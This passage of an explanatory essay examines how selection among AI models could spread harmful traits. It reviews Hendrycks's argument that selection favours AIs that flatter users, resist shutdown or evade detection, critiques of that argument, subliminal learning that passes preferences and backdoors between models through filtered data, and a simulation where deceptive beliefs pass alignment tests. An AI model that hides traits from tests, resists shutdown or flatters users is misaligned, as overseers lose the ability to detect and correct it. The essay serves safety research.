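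Using several tests at once has better experimental support. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalise, but methods that had to improve three to five benchmarks did. As with combined drugs, though, an unsafe variant would still pass if a single trait let it satisfy every benchmark.

Changing the tests between rounds should in theory also help. Suppose a faulty variant passes test A twice as often as an honest one and test B half as often. Ten rounds of test A would multiply the ratio of faulty to honest variants by 1,024, while ten rounds alternating A and B would leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents but leave this for future work. None of the three systems was used to compare changing tests with fixed ones, so their results don't show whether new faults would appear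 that pass both tests.

Keeping diverse lineages can raise scores, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did. Its effect on faults is untested. An archive could reduce them by preserving clean ancestors to which developers can return, or increase them by giving faulty agents a permanent chance of becoming parents. In population-based training, populations of 10 or fewer gave less reliable and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 models were enough for steady gains. Diversity mattered less in Anthropic's study, where the range of ideas wasn't correlated with performance. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only unusual methods, the winner did much better on Petri for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

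An archive also gives developers a record of every parent and every change, which no oncologist has. A developer who finds a fault can trace it to the agent where it began and remove all of that agent's descendants. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on whether such repairs work or whether the fault returns once the agents start changing again.

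## Successive generations of models and the market that chooses among them

In each of those automated systems, one team chose the test and one program applied it to every variant. Nobody designs the largest selection process in AI development, in which several companies release models, customers choose among them, and each company builds its next model partly on what worked in the last. Each round usually takes months. If customers or safety tests favour models with a certain fault, that fault could become more common over the years even though nobody wants it.

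### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that natural selection will act on AI systems and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

To support the first claim, he goes through Lewontin's three conditions:

- *Variation.* Hendrycks expects many AI systems instead of a single dominant one. An army, a company and a private user want different things, and a group of varied systems usually makes better decisions than one system alone.
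- *Inheritance*, which he calls retention. Developers copy earlier models, modify them or train new ones to imitate them. Even a model trained from scratch reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. The Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other, so exact copying isn't necessary.
- *Different rates of spread.* Customers buy more of some products than others. Suppliers keep improving the ones that sell, and competitors imitate them.

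Hendrycks therefore considers it settled that selection occurs, but not how strong it is. He expects strong selection if AI systems adapt quickly, differ a lot and face fierce competition.

His second claim is about which traits spread. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely seeming useful. He warned in 2023 that people who reward a model for answers they believe to be true may teach it to tell them what they want to hear. A system that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. In another example, one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding one has and a few more, so it will generally do better.

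He also sees a historical trend in which developers gave up some understanding of their systems at each step in return for better performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their makers hadn't planned.

The second claim depends heavily on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that helps a system's information spread at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, an AI that does a person's job so well that it replaces them has behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. The claim is easy to accept under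 so broad a definition, because most successful labour-saving products would qualify. But accepting it then gives us little reason to expect deception or resistance to being switched off, which are the traits that make the conclusion alarming.

Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but they don't determine which. In the Price equation, selection increases a trait only if the trait's covariance with growth is positive. Hendrycks's examples are reasons to expect a positive covariance for deception and power-seeking, but he doesn't measure it.

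### Wolves and dogs

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the term for any process that meets the conditions, including dog breeding, when he argues that selection will act on AI. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions that kill rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Those animals evolved without a breeder, and selective breeding has often produced the opposite traits.

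On their account, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which dogs have puppies, so dogs are domesticated. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. AI systems are so far domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't make them safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want. An army could breed lethal systems, just as some breeders want vicious dogs.

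Boudry and Friederich list other ways in which AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, planned changes instead of many small random ones. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so traits pass between model families as well as from one model to its successor. They think this exchange weakens natural selection as an explanation. But it could also help a harmful trait spread. Bacteria spread resistance partly by passing genes directly to their neighbours. Likewise, a feature that wins customers for one company can appear in its competitors' products within one model generation.

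In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipates this form of the breeding objection and argues that the breeders are under selection too. A company that refuses to build the most competitive model loses ground to one that builds it, so its choices reflect competition more than its own wishes. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that safety improved in two competitive industries. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. In his essay, Boudry adds that rivalry between states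 needn't favour selfish AI either, because no government wants a system that turns against its makers.

They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general AI system can fail in countless ways and its workings are largely opaque. They answer that breeders also worked without understanding heredity and still got what they selected for. But they mention that breeders, who controlled reproduction completely, sometimes produced poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again.

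### When a harmful trait would spread

Both sides' claims fit into one simple calculation. Suppose that a harmful trait makes a line of models grow by a factor of 1 + s in each generation, compared with lines that lack it. Suppose also that in each generation there is a chance d that someone notices the trait and ends the line. On average, the trait spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1, or equivalently d < s/(1 + s).

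| Growth advantage s | The trait spreads if the chance of detection per generation is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% |

Hendrycks in effect expects s to be large and d to be small. Boudry and Friederich expect customers and regulators to keep s small or negative and developers to keep d large. Air crashes fit their view well because everyone notices them.

The evidence from AI companies is mixed. GPT-4o's sycophancy, the kind of trait Hendrycks had warned of, had a positive s because users preferred the flattering version. OpenAI nevertheless withdrew that version within days, as a breeder would, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But people could see these faults in ordinary use or in a test. A fault that appears once in a million conversations, or only when a model works alone for days, could have a much smaller d.

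Customers also can't be relied on to select against faults they enjoy. Users may like a model that flatters them, whereas passengers gain nothing from a dangerous aircraft. Customers can push against safety in other ways too. Boudry notes that people complain about models that avoid every sensitive topic, so a company that makes its models more cautious may lose customers.

A more intelligent model might lower d by working out what its makers select for and hiding its other traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness, so this can't explain where selfishness comes from. They add that a gradual, Darwinian account would require each generation to become slightly more selfish without prompting its designers to respond. This answers the claim that selection would create deceptive intentions from nothing, but a trait can escape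 a filter without any intention, as resistance does in cancer cells and as stored test answers did when they took over in the reinforcement learning runs. A fault could build up in the same way if later models inherit it and successive tests miss it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish traits would probably evolve if AI systems began copying themselves without human control and competing for computing time, a situation they call "going feral". Boudry says Hendrycks's paper made him take such scenarios more seriously. Friederich, who had been more worried about AI than Boudry, now worries less about evolution but still worries about other dangers.

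### What the next model inherits

Successive models can share a base model, training data or a recipe, as versions of GPT-4o may have done. A developer can also train the new model on text that an older one wrote. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers generate training text with models on a large scale, refine a model on its own answers, or fine-tune an open model on answers from a version that already follows instructions. Text collected from the web also contains more and more AI writing, so a developer may train on an older model's output without knowing it.

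Experiments on *subliminal learning* have shown that a harmful habit can pass from an older model to a newer one by this route even after the developer removes every answer that shows it.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises their method:

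1. Give one model, the teacher, some trait. For example, instruct it to love cats.
2. Ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers, and collect its answers.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on those answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

The student often shows the teacher's preference even though it has seen only numbers. According to Vo and colleagues, Cloud's team had removed between 23% and 38% of the number answers for breaking the required format, and the student still acquired the trait. The trait was also passed on through code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports later work finding that a student can acquire a backdoor this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so an ordinary test is likely to miss it.

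In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a starting model or already behave very similarly. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the model's liking for owls is 3a + b, and the number it gives in reply to some question is 2a − b. Training on owl text moves the teacher's weights along the gradient of its liking for owls, say by 0.3 and 0.1, which raises its liking for owls by 1.0 and its number by 0.5. A student with the original weights then trains on the teacher's number, with half the squared error as its loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Its weights move by 0.10 and −0.05, which brings its number closer to the teacher's and also raises its liking for owls by 0.25.

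The same thing happens with any number of weights. Let g be the gradient of the trait and h the gradient of the number. If the teacher moves by εg, its number changes by ε(g·h). The student then moves by ηε(g·h)h, where η is the learning rate, so its trait changes by

ηε(g·h)².

A square is never negative, so a small step can leave the trait unchanged but can't reduce it. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. If the student starts from a different model, one factor g·h belongs to the teacher and the other to the student, so their product can be negative and the trait can fall.

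*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation. A student can pick up a preference from a pattern in the numbers only if the same internal structures connect the two in both models. The models therefore need the same starting weights, unless training on similar data produces the same structures in separate models.

Newer evidence suggests that separate models can share enough of this structure. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, and the size and design of the models. A trait could pass between models that differed in each of these respects. Vo and colleagues also cite work in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs. That work suggests that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts between different models may have failed because they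 used numbers.

Other replications have found limits to the effect. With a Qwen model of 7 billion weights, it worked for only some of the animals that Cloud and colleagues tried, though the results were more consistent with a more sensitive measure. Two other teams found it reliably only when they trained a small set of extra weights, and for one of them it vanished when they trained all the weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a different trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the exact trait could miss.

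The condition is easiest to meet within one company's series of models. If successive updates start from the same base, a new version may learn the old version's faults from its answers, even if the company discards the old weights.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives repeated transfer between models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They removed every answer that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and had that copy write the numbers for the next generation. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate lines.

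The first model mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about choosing an animal. Across the three lines, the rate fell from 55.6% in the first generation of students to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers, so the trait was still present after ten rounds.

Between the first and tenth generations, each model kept on average about 90% of its parent's rate. Selection did not cause this loss, because each parent had only one child. Selection would have to raise the rate by about 11% in each generation to cancel the loss. A developer who kept the best of several students could do this by accident if students with a preference for owls also scored higher on the test.

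Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had moved in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. By the tenth generation, this measure was still 57.5% of the teacher's level in one of the network's later layers. When they removed the standing instructions used throughout training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal measure stayed positive for every question. They then added the students' internal shift to the original model's activity, again without the standing instructions, and at the strongest setting the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. A safety test that used different instructions from the training would have missed this trait.

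The filter could also favour hidden traits. In two further trials, Vo and colleagues gave the teachers more trainable weights. These teachers wrote owls into 72–83% of their number answers, so the filter removed most of their data, and their students mentioned owls 1.7% of the time or not at all. Teachers that rarely mentioned owls in their number answers lost little data and passed on their preference for owls. Vo and colleagues don't describe this as selection, and the smaller training sets may explain the weak transfer. But if many teachers competed to supply training data, a filter like this would give the most influence to those whose trait didn't show in their data.

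The rates in these lines are not typical of all models. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because so much of those teachers' data passed the filter, and a fourth line, whose teacher answered mostly in words, did not pass on the trait. They studied only one harmless preference in one model. They note that the trait might grow instead of fading if each model continued from its parent's weights while people's preferences guided the training.

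### A simulated population of models

The market differs from a tumour on most of the five questions. It contains few variants, and engineers steer most of the changes. Surviving models are only partly parents of the next generation, through the weights, data and recipes that companies reuse. Selection relies on proxies such as sales, benchmark scores and safety tests, and customers' tastes probably change more slowly than the tests do. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied a simpler process in which models that score well on alignment tests become the parents of the next generation.

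The models in this simulation are lists of "beliefs", not neural networks. Each belief has a value v, which is positive if the belief does good and negative if it does harm, and a signal a, which raises or lowers the model's test score. The term *deceptive* describes a belief that is harmful but raises the score (v < 0 and a > 0), and doesn't imply any intention to deceive.

One round of the simulation works like this:

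1. Each question on the test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of the activated beliefs.
2. The computer draws parents at random, with chances proportional to e^(βF). At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is 4.5 times as likely to become a parent.
3. Each child copies its parent's beliefs. In runs with mutation, the computer may also replace some of them with random beliefs from the common pool.

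In the simplest version, v and a follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, which measures how well the test reflects real value. The starting share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

If v and a were independent, the deceptive beliefs would fill a 90-degree wedge, or a quarter, of a circular cloud of points. A correlation of ρ narrows the wedge to arccos(ρ). At ρ = 0.8, it is 37 degrees wide, or 0.10 of the circle. The share is 0.17 at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1.

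At ρ = 0, selection without mutation raised the deceptive share from 0.25 to 0.347, while the models' average value stayed near zero (−0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.120 between runs). The test removed beliefs with a low signal, whether harmful or not. About half of the remaining beliefs were still harmful, but more of the harmful ones were now the kind the test couldn't detect. The same happens when a developer discards the models that fail a test. At ρ = 1, the deceptive share was zero and the average value rose to 0.398.

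Stricter selection mainly made the population settle faster. Without mutation, no new beliefs appear, so the models eventually become copies of a few early models, and the outcome depends heavily on chance and on the initial beliefs.

### Deceptive beliefs that score well

In later versions, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters. Beneficial beliefs have an average value of 0.7 and deceptive ones −0.7, but both have an average signal of 0.7. Neutral beliefs have a lower average signal. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the test can't distinguish the average deceptive belief from the average beneficial one.

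The most striking result without mutation is the rise in deceptive beliefs from 0.1 to 0.318, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 0.1 is the share of beliefs at the start that came from the deceptive cluster. The 0.318 appears to be the share of all beliefs that are harmful and raise the score, which can include beliefs from the other two clusters. Many neutral beliefs meet this definition because their average value is only 0.1.

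The difference could be large. Suppose that each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions and that the other two clusters supply equal numbers of beliefs. The share of harmful beliefs that raise the score is then already 0.24 before any selection. Removing every belief that lowers the score, with no preference for harmful beliefs over good ones, would raise that share to 0.30 rather than triple it.

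Mutation had a clearer effect on test scores. At β = 15, the average score was 0.698 without mutation and 0.962 with it, because each generation brought new high-scoring beliefs to choose from. Real value didn't improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection, which Eicher treats as a decline. But if these runs varied as much as the three-cluster runs, where the standard deviation was about 0.125, the difference between two sets of 50 runs would have a standard error of about 0.025. That is as large as the decline itself, so chance could easily have produced it.

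Eicher then compared several changes with a baseline in which the test stayed the same and no mutation occurred:

- Mutation alone raised the test score by 0.150.
- Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs hardly affected the score and lowered real value by 0.060.
- Steadily improving the link between signal and value, which stands for better detection, cut the deceptive share by 0.044 but lowered the score by 0.101.
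- Mutation, changing tests and better detection together cut the deceptive share by 0.087 and raised real value by 0.122. The score changed by −0.006, which is within chance variation.

Only this combination reduced deception without lowering test scores. Eicher's conclusion lists test scores among the improvements, but the results show that they stayed the same.

Mutation makes a tumour harder to treat, but it makes sense that mutation helped here, because it can produce beliefs that are both good and high-scoring. A better test can then select them.

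The results don't show that all three changes are necessary, because Eicher didn't test them in pairs. Better detection and mutation might be enough without changing the tests. The three separate effects on the score add up to a gain of 0.059, but the combination produced no gain, so the changes interact and the separate results can't show whether two of them would be enough.

The simulation also leaves out much of what matters in practice. Its beliefs act independently, and a model's score is an average of their signals. Eicher sets the correlation between test scores and real value in advance, while real developers don't know how closely their tests track real value. The simulation can show what would follow if harmful models scored as well as good ones, but finding out how often they do requires tests on real models.

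Vo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, used real models but didn't select among them. Researchers could combine the two designs by training several students on their parent's answers in each generation, keeping the one that scores best on a safety test, and using it to teach the next generation. Comparing this series with one whose parents are chosen at random would show whether selection slows the loss of a hidden trait or makes the trait grow.
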